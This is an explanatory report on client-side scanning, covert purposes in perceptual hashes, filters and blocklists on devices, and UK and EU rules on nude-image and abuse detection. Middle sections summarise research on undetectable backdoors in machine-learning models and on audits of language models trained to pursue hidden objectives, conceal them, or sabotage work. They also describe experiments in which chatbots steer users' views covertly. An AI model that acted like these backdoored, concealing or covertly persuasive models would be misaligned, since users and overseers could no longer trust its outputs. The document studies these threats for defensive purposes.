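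Hooda and colleagues then varied the threshold and found that more robust detection brought more risk of misuse. In most of their tests, as they loosened the threshold, the share of photos of the place that the system flagged rose faster than the share of edited illegal pictures it flagged. To suppress the surveillance, they had to tighten NeuralHash's threshold from between 9 and 10 differing bits to about 2, which cut the share of moderately edited illegal pictures it caught from about 40% to 2%. Suppressing the surveillance in PDQ cut that share from about 30% to 15%.

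Apple's plan required identical hashes, which is stricter still. It would have resisted this attack well, but on these figures it would also have missed most edited copies. Hooda and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should deploy such scanners. They suggest that curators could make the attack harder with software that recognises pictures unlike the usual illegal material, or with hash functions trained to resist deliberate alterations. The second option would not work for PDQ, which is not a trained function.

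### What the proofs about undetectable backdoors cover

Both studies leave open whether examining a model thoroughly enough will always reveal what its maker has hidden. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some hidden functions in some models can go undetected however thorough the examination.

In one example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it guarantee approval of any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. This mechanism, called a backdoor, is undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

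"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier that nobody can detect just by submitting inputs and observing outputs. The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The construction uses digital signatures like those on software updates. The classifier treats part of each input as a signed message, and a valid signature switches the output to whatever the attacker wants. Without the private key, nobody can find even one input that triggers the switch.

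An on-device model gives inspectors more than that, because the weights are on their own phones. They still could not produce a triggering input, but they might notice that the network contains a signature check, which the construction does not hide.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result, that an inspector who has the weights and the training data still cannot tell whether the model was tampered with. This result covers a much narrower class of models, those with a single hidden layer whose numbers the trainer draws at random and then leaves alone. The trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. In one version of the construction, detecting the tampering would require solving lattice problems, which also underlie much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. Another version relies on the difficulty of finding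 a faint pattern confined to a few of many variables.

This proof does not apply to NeuralHash, which has more than one hidden layer, or to most modern networks, because training keeps adjusting their initial random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to networks with many layers. The tampered and untampered models are so alike statistically that even someone with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart.

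Their backdoor is a key that lets the maker take any input and produce a distant one with almost the same network output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, others cannot do this efficiently. A similar collision in a perceptual hash would make two different images match. But the theorem holds only if the network's first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and if the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences very much. A typical image model does not meet these conditions because it learns its first layer. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two other constructions from 2026 that aim at practical image classifiers, with weaker guarantees.

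These backdoors also differ from the hidden face recogniser in that they respond to inputs prepared by someone with the key. In a scanner, that person could let an insider's pictures through or make a planted picture trigger a report. The backdoor would not find a dissident in friends' ordinary holiday photos, because nobody has used the key on those photos. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that undetectability requires the triggering inputs to be vanishingly rare among normal ones, whereas a face recogniser is useful only if it responds to normal photos. The theorems therefore show that publishing the weights is no general guarantee against hidden functions, but not that a scanner could conceal face recognition from an inspector with the right photos.

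A more recent theorem, from *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), limits an attacker whose backdoor reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples. If a training procedure can teach a model to recognise the trigger from *m* labelled examples, a defender who has *m* such examples can run the same procedure and get a working copy of the trigger rule, so the rule cannot be cryptographically hard to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models and found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

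This defense offers more protection against outsiders who slip bad examples into a training set than against the company that trains the model, which can tamper with the random numbers or the weights directly. The defender also needs examples of the trigger. Someone inspecting a scanner lacks these, because anyone who had photos of the target would already know whom to test for.

### Audits that look for hidden objectives

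Researchers have also run practical tests in which they plant something in a model and ask others to find it. Most of this work is on language models, so it is relevant to on-device assistants that could steer their users.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model at the AI company Anthropic to do whatever it had learned automated graders reward, even when users would not want it. For example, the graders supposedly rewarded chocolate in recipes, whether or not it belonged there. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model and samples of its training data found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model, and failed to find it.

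*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to access to the training data. That fits Marks and colleagues' account, in which the three teams succeeded by finding the few documents that described the graders' supposed preferences. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to inspect a model on a phone, because outsiders can often extract its weights but seldom have its training data. No team in the game worked with the weights but without the training data.

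In a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them, including secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. An automated investigator, run by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator used only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised that to 58.0%.

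Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse than the best tools based on prompting. Every kind of tool did worse when the model had learned its behaviour from example conversations and had been trained more strongly against confessing. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a more capable investigator might find more. Ten guesses is also generous for an audit that might lead to an accusation.

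Auditors do better when nobody has tried to hide anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a human auditor five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage its own work. With help from an automated agent, the auditor sorted all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own summary and scores revealed only one of the saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over about 2,100 test conversations obscured it. Nobody had trained these models to conceal the sabotage, so the result is weak evidence of how auditors would do against a supplier who wants to deceive them.

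These methods carry over poorly to image detectors. The most successful ones depend on getting a language model to produce revealing text, but a perceptual hash returns only a string of bits.

### How much power the attacker needs

These researchers showed that a scanner can be given a hidden second purpose, but none of them found one in a deployed scanner. Jain and colleagues built their own hash function, and Hooda and colleagues ran the real NeuralHash and PDQ against a list they had made up.

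Laboratory models prove little about products, and their results could overstate or understate the risk. A product would face real photos, stricter thresholds and suspicious engineers. But Jain and colleagues trained each model in about 30 hours on two graphics processors and lacked the resources to search for better settings. They call their results a lower bound on what a government could achieve.

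A more serious objection is that the attacker needs so much control. Someone who supplies the detector, influences the list and receives the reports might have easier ways to spy, and a government with that much power could openly order a wider search. A vendor could copy photos with a few lines of ordinary code in an update, but outsiders could find that code more easily than a purpose hidden in the weights. The attack could also work through an honest vendor if the law requires it to install a detector that someone else trained.

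The easiest thing to deny an attacker is access to the reports. Google Messages' nudity filter would be useless for finding a person because, by Google's account, neither the pictures nor the results reach anyone else. Apple's plan would have sent reports, and its threshold of 30 matches would not have protected the target for long. At a detection rate of 67%, about 45 photos of the target would be enough to reach it, and many people keep more than that of themselves. This assumes that a dual-purpose hash would work as well with exact matching, which Jain and colleagues did not test. Human review would have been a better defence, since an honest reviewer would see a portrait and dismiss it. But it fails if the reviewers work for the attacker, or if the law sends every flagged picture to the authorities before anyone can dismiss it.

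Vendors could also avoid trusting a single supplier with the training. Apple said that NeuralHash had not been trained on CSAM, so an independent group could in principle train a similar hash on public photos without handling illegal material. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss methods by which a trainer can prove that it followed an agreed procedure. Their own backdoor is hidden in the random numbers used for training, so these numbers would have to come from the client or from several servers, at least one of them honest. The proofs make training considerably more expensive, and they are much harder to apply when the supplier also provides the expertise and designs the procedure.

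A simpler defence would be to report an image only if it matched under two hash functions from unrelated suppliers. A portrait that one function had secretly learned to recognise would normally fail the other, so an attacker would have to corrupt both suppliers. Apple's second hash would have given this protection against outsiders, but Apple controlled both hashes. A scanner could also use a published formula such as PDQ, which has no learned weights. Jain and colleagues think that hiding a second purpose in such a formula would be harder, though not impossible, and that the scanner would miss more copies and produce more false matches. Using a formula would not stop an attack through the list, as the PDQ results for the two rooms and the tourist sites show.

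## Models and filters that refuse, censor or steer

Software can censor or steer a user without reporting to the attacker, because it acts on the device by hiding content, declining a request or suggesting one sentence rather than another. A scanner with a hidden purpose, by contrast, is of little use to an attacker who never receives its reports.

### Where a refusal comes from

Someone who asks a phone's writing assistant for help and gets an apology usually can't tell which part of the software caused the refusal. It may have been a blocklist, a file of words and patterns that ordinary code compares with the request or the answer. Without the blocklist, the model might have answered. The user may see an error message, or nothing if the code silently removes the offending item. The vendor can change what is blocked just by replacing this small file, and researchers who obtain it can read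 exactly what is on the list.

The vendor may instead have trained the model to refuse, using many examples in which the desired response is to decline. There is then no list to read, because the tendency to refuse is spread across the model's weights. A model trained this way can refuse forbidden requests that avoid the obvious words, but it can also refuse harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. To change what the model refuses, the vendor normally ships new weights, either for the whole model or as a small LoRA file. The user then notices that the model refuses a request it accepted last week.

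With steering, the user gets an answer and has little reason to suspect anything. An update could change the weights, or only the hidden instructions that the software adds to each request. To notice the change, the user would have to compare the answers with those of an older version or another product.

Some refusals come from a server rather than the device. When someone asks Paint for an image, a server checks the written description before Paint draws it, so Microsoft can change what Paint refuses to draw without updating anyone's computer.

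### The list on Xiaomi phones

In September 2021 Lithuania's deputy defence minister advised people not to buy Chinese phones and to get rid of those they had. One reason was a file on the Xiaomi Mi 10T 5G called MiAdBlacklistConfig. *Assessment of cybersecurity of mobile devices supporting 5G technology sold in Lithuania* (2021), by the country's National Cyber Security Centre, reports that seven preinstalled apps, including the web browser and the music player, regularly downloaded the file from a server in Singapore. Its 449 entries, in Chinese, included "Free Tibet", "Long live Taiwan's independence" and the broadcaster Voice of America, but also al-Qaeda's North African branch.

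The investigators also found code for filtering content against the list. Xiaomi had switched the filter off for the European Union, but the phone kept downloading new versions of the list. Tautvydas Bakšys, head of the centre's innovation and training division, warned in a Lithuanian defence ministry statement that the filter could be activated remotely "at any time without the user's permission".

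The code that the investigators published supports a narrower reading than the ministry's description of a filter for whatever the user downloads. It compares an advertisement's title and text with each listed term and blocks the advertisement if it finds a match. Nothing in that fragment handles web pages or messages. XDA Developers, a website about Android software, made the same objection. *Xiaomi phones seem to have a built-in 'censorship' blacklist* (Smith, 2021) reports that XDA counted 2,210 entries, including rival phone brands, "download bollywood song" and Xiaomi's own name. Those entries make much more sense in an advertising filter than in a tool of political censorship.

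Xiaomi offered the same explanation in LRT's *Xiaomi rejects Lithuanian report on security risks in its smartphones* (2021). It said that the software manages advertisements, that its phones do not filter users' communications, and that the list protects people from pornography, hate speech and "references that could be outrageous to users".

Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, examined Xiaomi phones for several months. Rinke and Knolle reported for Reuters in early 2022 that the agency had found no evidence of censorship functions and no anomalies that called for further investigation. Mohan reports in *German cybersecurity watchdog says it found no evidence of censorship* that Xiaomi welcomed this as confirmation of its commitment to privacy and security. The German finding is compatible with the Lithuanian one, since Lithuania had found the filter inactive on a European phone,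 but it is weak evidence about phones sold outside Europe.

Taipei Times (2022) reports that Taiwan's communications regulator tested a Xiaomi phone sold there and found the same file reaching it through seven built-in apps. Taiwan News puts the number of sensitive terms at more than 2,000. The regulator went further than Lithuania by asserting that the software could block links to related websites and send browsing history to Beijing. Xiaomi denied restricting what users do or collecting data on it. The press accounts of the Taiwanese test include no code, so the fragment from Lithuania, which concerns advertisements, remains the best public evidence of what the filter did.

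A political advertising filter still matters. If a newspaper or campaign group had paid for an advertisement mentioning Tibet, phones with an active filter could have hidden it without their users knowing. But many headlines described the filter as censoring what people read and write, which would go much further.

The political terms had disappeared from Xiaomi's servers by the time the Taiwanese regulator announced its results. Whatever the list was for, Xiaomi could change it on phones around the world without updating the operating system. The regulator pointed out that Xiaomi could restore the terms the same way.

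### Keyword lists in Chinese apps

Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has documented clearer cases of censorship in messaging apps. In 2013 it reported that LINE, a Japanese messaging app, downloaded a list of banned words when a user set their region to China, and blocked messages that contained them. Users elsewhere had the same software, but the filter was inactive. TOM-Skype, the Chinese edition of Skype, combined a keyword filter with surveillance. In 2008 Nart Villeneuve, then a researcher at Citizen Lab, found that the app uploaded messages containing sensitive words to servers in China.

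WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, filters messages on its servers instead. In *One App, Two Systems* (2016), Citizen Lab found that WeChat applied keyword censorship to accounts registered with mainland Chinese phone numbers, even if the owner later switched to a foreign number. It did not deliver blocked messages and told neither the sender nor the recipient.

As with Apple's two hashes, the location of the filter determined what outsiders could learn. Researchers could extract and read LINE's full list from the app. For WeChat, they had to send test messages between accounts and record which ones arrived, so they could find only the banned terms they thought to try.

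### The filters around Apple's models

Apple's language models for phones and computers come with blocklists too, in files separate from the weights. In July 2025 an independent developer decrypted and published the files. They contain exact phrases and more flexible text patterns, with separate instructions for rejecting a request or answer, deleting the matching words, or replacing them.

A user who gets a rejection knows that something went wrong and can rephrase the request or write the text without help. When the software deletes or replaces a phrase, however, the user may take the result for the model's own wording. Most of the published entries that drew attention concerned slurs, violence and other material that many companies keep out of their products, and encrypting such a file does not in itself show bad faith. But because the file was encrypted, the public learned the rules from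 an outsider rather than from Apple.

A rule that looks like ordinary product safety in one country could serve a government in another. Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that Apple planned to sell iPhones in China with its own on-device models and Alibaba software that would censor the models' output to satisfy the Chinese authorities. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, confirmed that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in Chinese iPhones, but he did not confirm how any filter would work. By the end of 2025, Apple had not launched its AI features in mainland China. Bloomberg's report describes a plan, so it is weaker evidence than files taken from a phone. The design is technically plausible because a separate filter would let Apple keep nearly the same weights everywhere and change the rules by region.

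### Experiments with biased writing assistants

Steering is harder to document than a blocklist, which is a file that someone can eventually find. Most of the evidence on steering therefore comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately biased an assistant. None of these experiments involved a vendor's update.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, much as email programs do. Half of them got suggestions in favor of social media, and the other half got suggestions against it. The researchers used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, and did not retrain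 it. They inserted a hidden instruction into the text the model received, and a second one close to the latest sentence because the suggestions otherwise tended to match the writer's own opinion.

The suggestions roughly doubled how often participants argued for the assistant's side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of participants whose assistant favoured social media said it is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The assistant moved the opinions in the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) and the survey answers by about 0.2 in either direction.

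Laziness explains only part of the effect. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and took 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The effect was largest among people who finished quickly, but still substantial among those who spent four to six minutes. Few participants noticed the bias. Of those whose views matched the assistant's suggestions, 10% thought the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views didn't.

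The experiment had weaknesses. Jakesch and colleagues did not record participants' opinions beforehand, and they measured the change only minutes later. They also chose a topic on which few people have fixed loyalties.

A March 2026 follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original study, addressed some of these problems. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. On a five-point scale, those who wrote with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a plain list before writing, and their opinions moved less, so the way the assistant presents an argument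 seems to matter as well as the argument itself.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people and, weeks later, had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who received the assistant's suggestions moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, while the control group's did not change. Across the study, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions found them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

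Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted their views. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's writing session, and analysed logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often arrived before writers had worked out what they thought, so the writers began to judge and develop the assistant's ideas instead of searching for their own. Topics the assistant raised were more likely to appear in the essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had directly accepted. Writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the result.

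Warnings did not help in Williams-Ceci's second experiment, whether the researchers told people about the bias before they wrote or just afterwards. But Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that stressing how often the AI was wrong made participants in a medical task less likely to follow its incorrect advice. Unlike incorrect medical advice, a one-sided argument for the death penalty may contain no factual errors to find, so knowing about the bias may not tell the reader what to correct.

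### Assistants that nobody meant to bias

Ordinary AI assistants also change what people appear to think. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another version from the writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the writer could edit it freely. Over 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which involved AI.

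Writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident when they used AI. Most had said they did not want an assistant to make their politics look more extreme. Yet writers edited only 23% of the AI versions and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. In a follow-up experiment, a warning about these distortions had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the text or which version they chose.

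The three models generally pushed in the same direction, so it is unlikely that one company chose to polarise its users. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a similar effect in editing, where language models asked only to correct an essay's grammar also changed its claims. Small distortions like these make deliberate steering harder to detect. To detect an update that makes people's letters slightly more favourable to some policy, an observer first has to know how much the previous version already shifted them.

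Summaries can also influence readers. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 participants looked at mock search results on disputed issues. Those shown an AI summary reported attitudes closer to its position than those shown none, and the effect was larger when the summary was at the top of the page. A browser that summarises pages on the device could have a similar effect, although the experiment did not test one.

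### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

Most of these experiments exposed people to a chosen topic for a few minutes. The best test of what happens in daily use is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other common features, and 3,160 people used it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

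After eight weeks, these participants had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, which the researchers equate to about one percentage point in a hypothetical vote. The low end of the uncertainty range is roughly zero. By contrast, one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

Velez and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how seldom basic income came up. They had chosen the topic because it relates to everyday talk about jobs and money, and partway through the study they added economic news and suggested conversation topics for everyone. Still, 40% of the participants with the covert chatbot never saw it mentioned.

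Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. If the covert arguments affected only the 60% who encountered them, the average effect on those people was about 0.06 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.6), still only a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. A passing remark inside an answer about household budgets is probably less persuasive than a sustained argument.

A writing assistant has less of this problem than a chatbot, because it doesn't have to raise the subject. When someone starts a letter to a newspaper about the death penalty, the assistant can make suggestions while they are deciding what to say. The effect would still be limited to people who write about the issue, and nobody has measured it over months of normal use. The experiments show that covert steering can work over a short period, but they don't support the idea that a vendor could quietly remake public opinion.

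In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. This is the clearest public case of a deployed product pushing a political claim, and users noticed it at once. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Grok runs on xAI's servers, so this was not an update to anyone's device, but it shows how quickly a few lines of hidden text can alter what a product tells all its users.

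There is no comparable documented case of a vendor covertly steering its users' opinions through an update to an on-device model. The evidence consists of experiments, blocklists that affect what people see or send, and the Grok episode. The lack of a documented case is only mildly reassuring, because detecting a slight bias in a model's suggestions requires giving the old and new versions the same large set of requests and comparing the answers. Vendors make that comparison difficult when they replace models without notice.

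### When a safety fix becomes censorship

One update could make a phone's writing assistant refuse to help someone order a dangerous quantity of painkillers, and another could make it refuse to help announce a street protest. Both updates could be a few lines in the same blocklist, or new weights trained in the same way. They differ in the rule they enforce and in how the vendor treats the people subject to it.

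*Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021) divides content moderation into six phases: defining what is forbidden, detecting it, evaluating it, enforcing the rule, hearing appeals, and educating users. Public arguments about on-device filters mostly concern detection and enforcement, but the difference between safety and censorship depends more on the other phases.

Disclosure is the easiest requirement to meet. Publishing every term on a list would help people evade it, but a vendor can publish the categories and announce when they change. Xiaomi's users learned about the political entries from a foreign government. Even if the list was only for advertisements, keeping it secret made it hard to rule out worse uses.

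User choice matters a lot when a rule protects only the user, as with the optional nudity warnings in Google Messages, but less when the content harms somebody else. Few people would call it censorship if a picture generator refused to make sexual images of a real child, even if users couldn't turn the refusal off.

It also matters who set the rule, but a legal basis doesn't settle whether a restriction is justified. Chinese law requires companies to suppress political speech, and some democratic governments want devices to block nudity. A law at least shows people whom to criticise, and in a democracy they may be able to change it. When a vendor acts on an informal request from officials, users have no identifiable author to criticise and no law to change.

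On-device filters are weakest at handling appeals. Kamara and colleagues cite figures for two quarters of 2019 in which users appealed against less than 1% of Facebook's 4.8 billion removals. Facebook still restored 10.1 million items, which it could do because it had kept a record of what it removed. When a model on a phone refuses a request and reports nothing, the user's privacy is protected, but the vendor may never learn about the mistake and the user may have nobody to complain to. An override would help in many cases, as would a button for sending the refused request to the vendor, but users can't use either when they don't notice that the model has left something out.

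On these criteria, the painkiller refusal is a safety fix if the vendor announces it, explains it when it occurs and corrects it when it stops a pharmacist from doing ordinary work. The protest refusal is censorship, even if an official calls it a public safety measure, because it prevents lawful political activity. Blanket rules are harder to classify. A vendor might make its assistant decline all questions about candidates before an election for fear of giving wrong answers. That would deprive people of useful information, but it would treat the candidates alike, and outsiders could check this by asking the same questions about each one. If the assistant refused to list one candidate's failings but listed the other's, the vendor could no longer defend the rule as caution about errors.

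## Government orders to scan or block on devices

A vendor may change what a device blocks because a government wants it to, and how much the public learns depends on the government's method. If a legislature passes a law requiring a detector, anyone can read the law, and companies and users can challenge it in court. Ministers can instead press companies to act voluntarily, often by threatening such a law, and settle the details in private talks. In some countries, officials can also secretly order a company to alter its product and forbid it to tell anyone. In each case, a phone would accept the resulting update because the vendor's signature would be genuine.

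### Britain's plan to block nude images

In December 2025, the British government's strategy on violence against women and girls set the aim of making it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images. Ministers hoped at first that companies would cooperate voluntarily, but within nine months they were planning a law.

On 8 June 2026 Keir Starmer, then UK prime minister, gave Apple and Google three months to block nude images on phones and tablets. According to the South China Morning Post's *UK's Starmer gives Apple, Google 3 months* (2026), the demand covered devices already in use as well as new ones, and adults would have to verify their age to take or view nude images. If the companies did not comply, the government would legislate, with fines and, as a last resort, criminal liability for executives.

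*UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, told the House of Commons on 8 September that the companies had made "significant commitments", including changes to their operating systems. The government considered these insufficient, and Nandy then committed it to a law, without giving a date.

The government published its plan the next day. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) states three principles for the law:

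- Nobody under 18 should be able to take, view or send nude images, so devices must block them in every feature, including the camera and other companies' apps.
- The filters must be on by default, so that parents do not have to do anything.
- Only adults who have verified their age through a robust check should be able to take, view or send such images.

Under these rules, a phone would treat its owner as a child until the owner proved they were an adult. The government also said it would reconsider whether it needed a law if the companies built the protections themselves, so they remain under pressure to act voluntarily while officials draft the bill.

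Apple's existing feature shows how far apart the two sides are. Communication Safety, which blurs nude pictures on children's accounts, is on automatically for everyone under 18 in iOS 27 (Bergmann, 2026, *Großbritannien*). Blurring a picture in some apps is much less restrictive than preventing anyone from taking it. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that neither Apple's nor Google's system currently blocks people from taking or sending nude images across the whole device.

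### The case for blocking

The government's argument rests mainly on pictures that children take of themselves, often because someone has tricked or threatened them. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found such pictures in 91% of the reports of online abuse it recorded in 2024. A classifier in the camera could in principle stop a child from taking a new picture, which checking against a list of known images cannot do.

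The clearest example is sextortion, in which an offender persuades a teenager to send a nude picture and then threatens to publish it unless the teenager pays or sends more. The IWF's Report Remove service, which helps young people get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 19 reports of sextortion in 2022 and 394 in 2025. In August 2026 the charity said that it had received more reports in the latest six-month period than in all of 2025.

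Part of that growth may be because more young people have heard of the service, and none of these figures measures how many cases a filter would prevent. An offender could get the victim to use a device without a filter, or make a fake nude from an ordinary photo. But the government is right that preventing an offender from getting an image helps the victim much more than reporting it after it has circulated.

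Some politicians want to go further. In November 2026 Lord Nash, a Conservative peer, and Jess Phillips, a Labour MP, led a cross-party campaign for compulsory filters on every phone and tablet, whatever the age of its owner. When she resigned as safeguarding minister in May, Phillips had criticised the government for hesitating over protection on devices. Bergmann, citing the Observer, reports that the filters would obscure suspected child abuse images before they appeared on the screen and stop people from creating or livestreaming them. Vendors would have to use a compulsory update to add the filters to phones already sold.

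The campaign also cites figures from the IWF, a charity that confirmed more than 312,000 reports of abuse material in 2025, 7% more than the year before. The number of AI-generated abuse videos it found rose from 13 to about 3,440, which is why the campaigners explicitly include AI-generated material.

The campaigners' filter would be harder to build than the government's. The government's filter only has to recognise nudity, and an adult it wrongly blocks can verify their age and carry on. The campaigners want a filter for abuse material that stays on for adults, so it would have to judge whether the person in a new picture is under 18, which even people often cannot do reliably. If it wrongly blocked an adult's lawful picture of a young-looking partner, the adult could not lift the block by verifying their age. Bergmann points out that the proposals do not say how accurate the filters must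 be or what happens after a false alarm. If the government does not adopt the campaigners' idea, Nash intends to propose it as an amendment to a planned national security bill. The House of Lords has rejected similar amendments from him before.

### Blocking is not reporting

None of the government's three principles requires a phone to report what it has blocked. A filter could classify a picture, refuse to save it and discard the result without Apple or the police learning that the picture had existed. This is still client-side scanning, but a mistake would lose the user a picture rather than contribute to a police report, as it could have under Apple's 2021 plan.

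Mistakes would be common, though, because a filter that covers every app would check so many pictures. Suppose it wrongly blocks one harmless picture in 1,000 and a teenager sees 300 pictures a day. It would block about two harmless pictures a week. Some of these could matter, such as a photo of a rash for a doctor or an illustration in a biology lesson. The "impossible" standard makes this problem worse because no classifier catches every nude picture, and a vendor that faces fines for the ones it misses has reason to lower the threshold for blocking, even if that means blocking more harmless pictures.

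The age check can also send information off the phone. An adult has to give Apple, Google or a specialist company some evidence of age, and a leaked record that they asked to unlock nude images could embarrass them. The risk depends on the method. A vendor that already knows an account belongs to an adult needs to collect nothing more, and it could apply the result to the whole device so that the check reveals little about what the person wants to view.

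Privacy experts told the press in September that the plan meant scanning on the device. Signal, which makes an encrypted messaging app, had objected to such scanning long before. Its president, Meredith Whittaker, argues that encryption protects nobody if software reads the message before encrypting it. She said in October 2025 that Signal would leave the European market rather than build scanning into its app.

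Britain's plan might not give Signal that choice. If the operating system has to block nude images in other companies' apps, Apple and Google could apply the filter to Signal without its cooperation. Signal resisted similar access in May 2025, when it began using a Windows feature meant for copyrighted films to black out its window in the snapshots that Microsoft Recall takes. That was possible only because Windows offers the feature to apps, and a law that covers every app would probably bar operating systems from offering a similar exemption from the filter.

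In 2021, a group of security researchers argued more broadly that client-side scanning amounts in practice to bulk interception spread across every device, as *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) recounts. That description fits a scanner that reports its findings better than one that only blocks, since interception normally means that someone else gets the message. With a filter that only blocks, Signal's users would keep their messages confidential but lose some control over what their own phones will send. The researchers' warning would become much more relevant if a later update made the filter report what it finds.

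### The European Union's dispute over private messages

The European Union's dispute is mainly about reporting. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse, which opponents call Chat Control. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, explains that the original draft would have used client-side scanning to cover end-to-end encrypted messages. The European Parliament rejected that part in 2023, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, also rejected it after years of negotiation.

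The Parliament and the Council disagreed about what should replace it. The Parliament kept compulsory detection orders but wanted a court to issue each one against people already linked to such offences. The Council's position of November 2025 dropped compulsory orders and let companies choose whether to scan. Paulic's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reports that Magnus Brunner, the commissioner responsible, was disappointed by the Council's weaker text and preferred the Parliament's. Negotiations between the three institutions, known as a trilogue, began on 9 December 2025.

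Meanwhile, EU privacy rules generally forbid companies to search private messages, but a temporary exception had let them scan voluntarily for abuse material. On 26 March 2026 the Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the exception, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*, and it lapsed after 3 April. It came back in July through what Rudl describes as a political manoeuvre by the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola. Patrick Breyer's *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0* (2026) records 314 votes against and 276 in favour, but the votes against were not enough to stop it. Breyer, a former member of the Parliament, is a leading campaigner against the law.

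Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 allows voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028 and expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted communications. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo as the companies that scan voluntarily. Because the regulation excludes encrypted messages, companies can scan on their servers without putting a detector on anyone's phone.

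These companies report what they find, so their errors affect people differently from those of a nudity filter. Bergmann cites Germany's federal police, who judged that nearly half of the roughly 206,000 tips they received from the United States in 2024 were not criminally relevant. This shows how many people's private material can reach the police without evidence of a crime, but it doesn't measure the matching software's error rate, because a correctly recognised picture may be legal in Germany. Better figures should follow, because according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), companies that use the exception must publish their numbers of matches and false positives from 1 February 2027.

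The permanent law was still under negotiation in early December 2026. By late November the two sides had reached these positions on private messages:

| | Council | Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a search | The company, voluntarily | The authorities, with a judge's approval |
| Whose messages | Potentially everyone's on a service | Those of specific suspects |
| What to look for | At least nine governments want known images, new images and grooming; some want only known images | Known images only |

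Grooming here means an adult approaching a child online with the aim of sexual abuse. Detecting it requires analysing conversations, so matching images against a list of fingerprints does not work. France and Hungary treat the inclusion of grooming as a condition for agreement.

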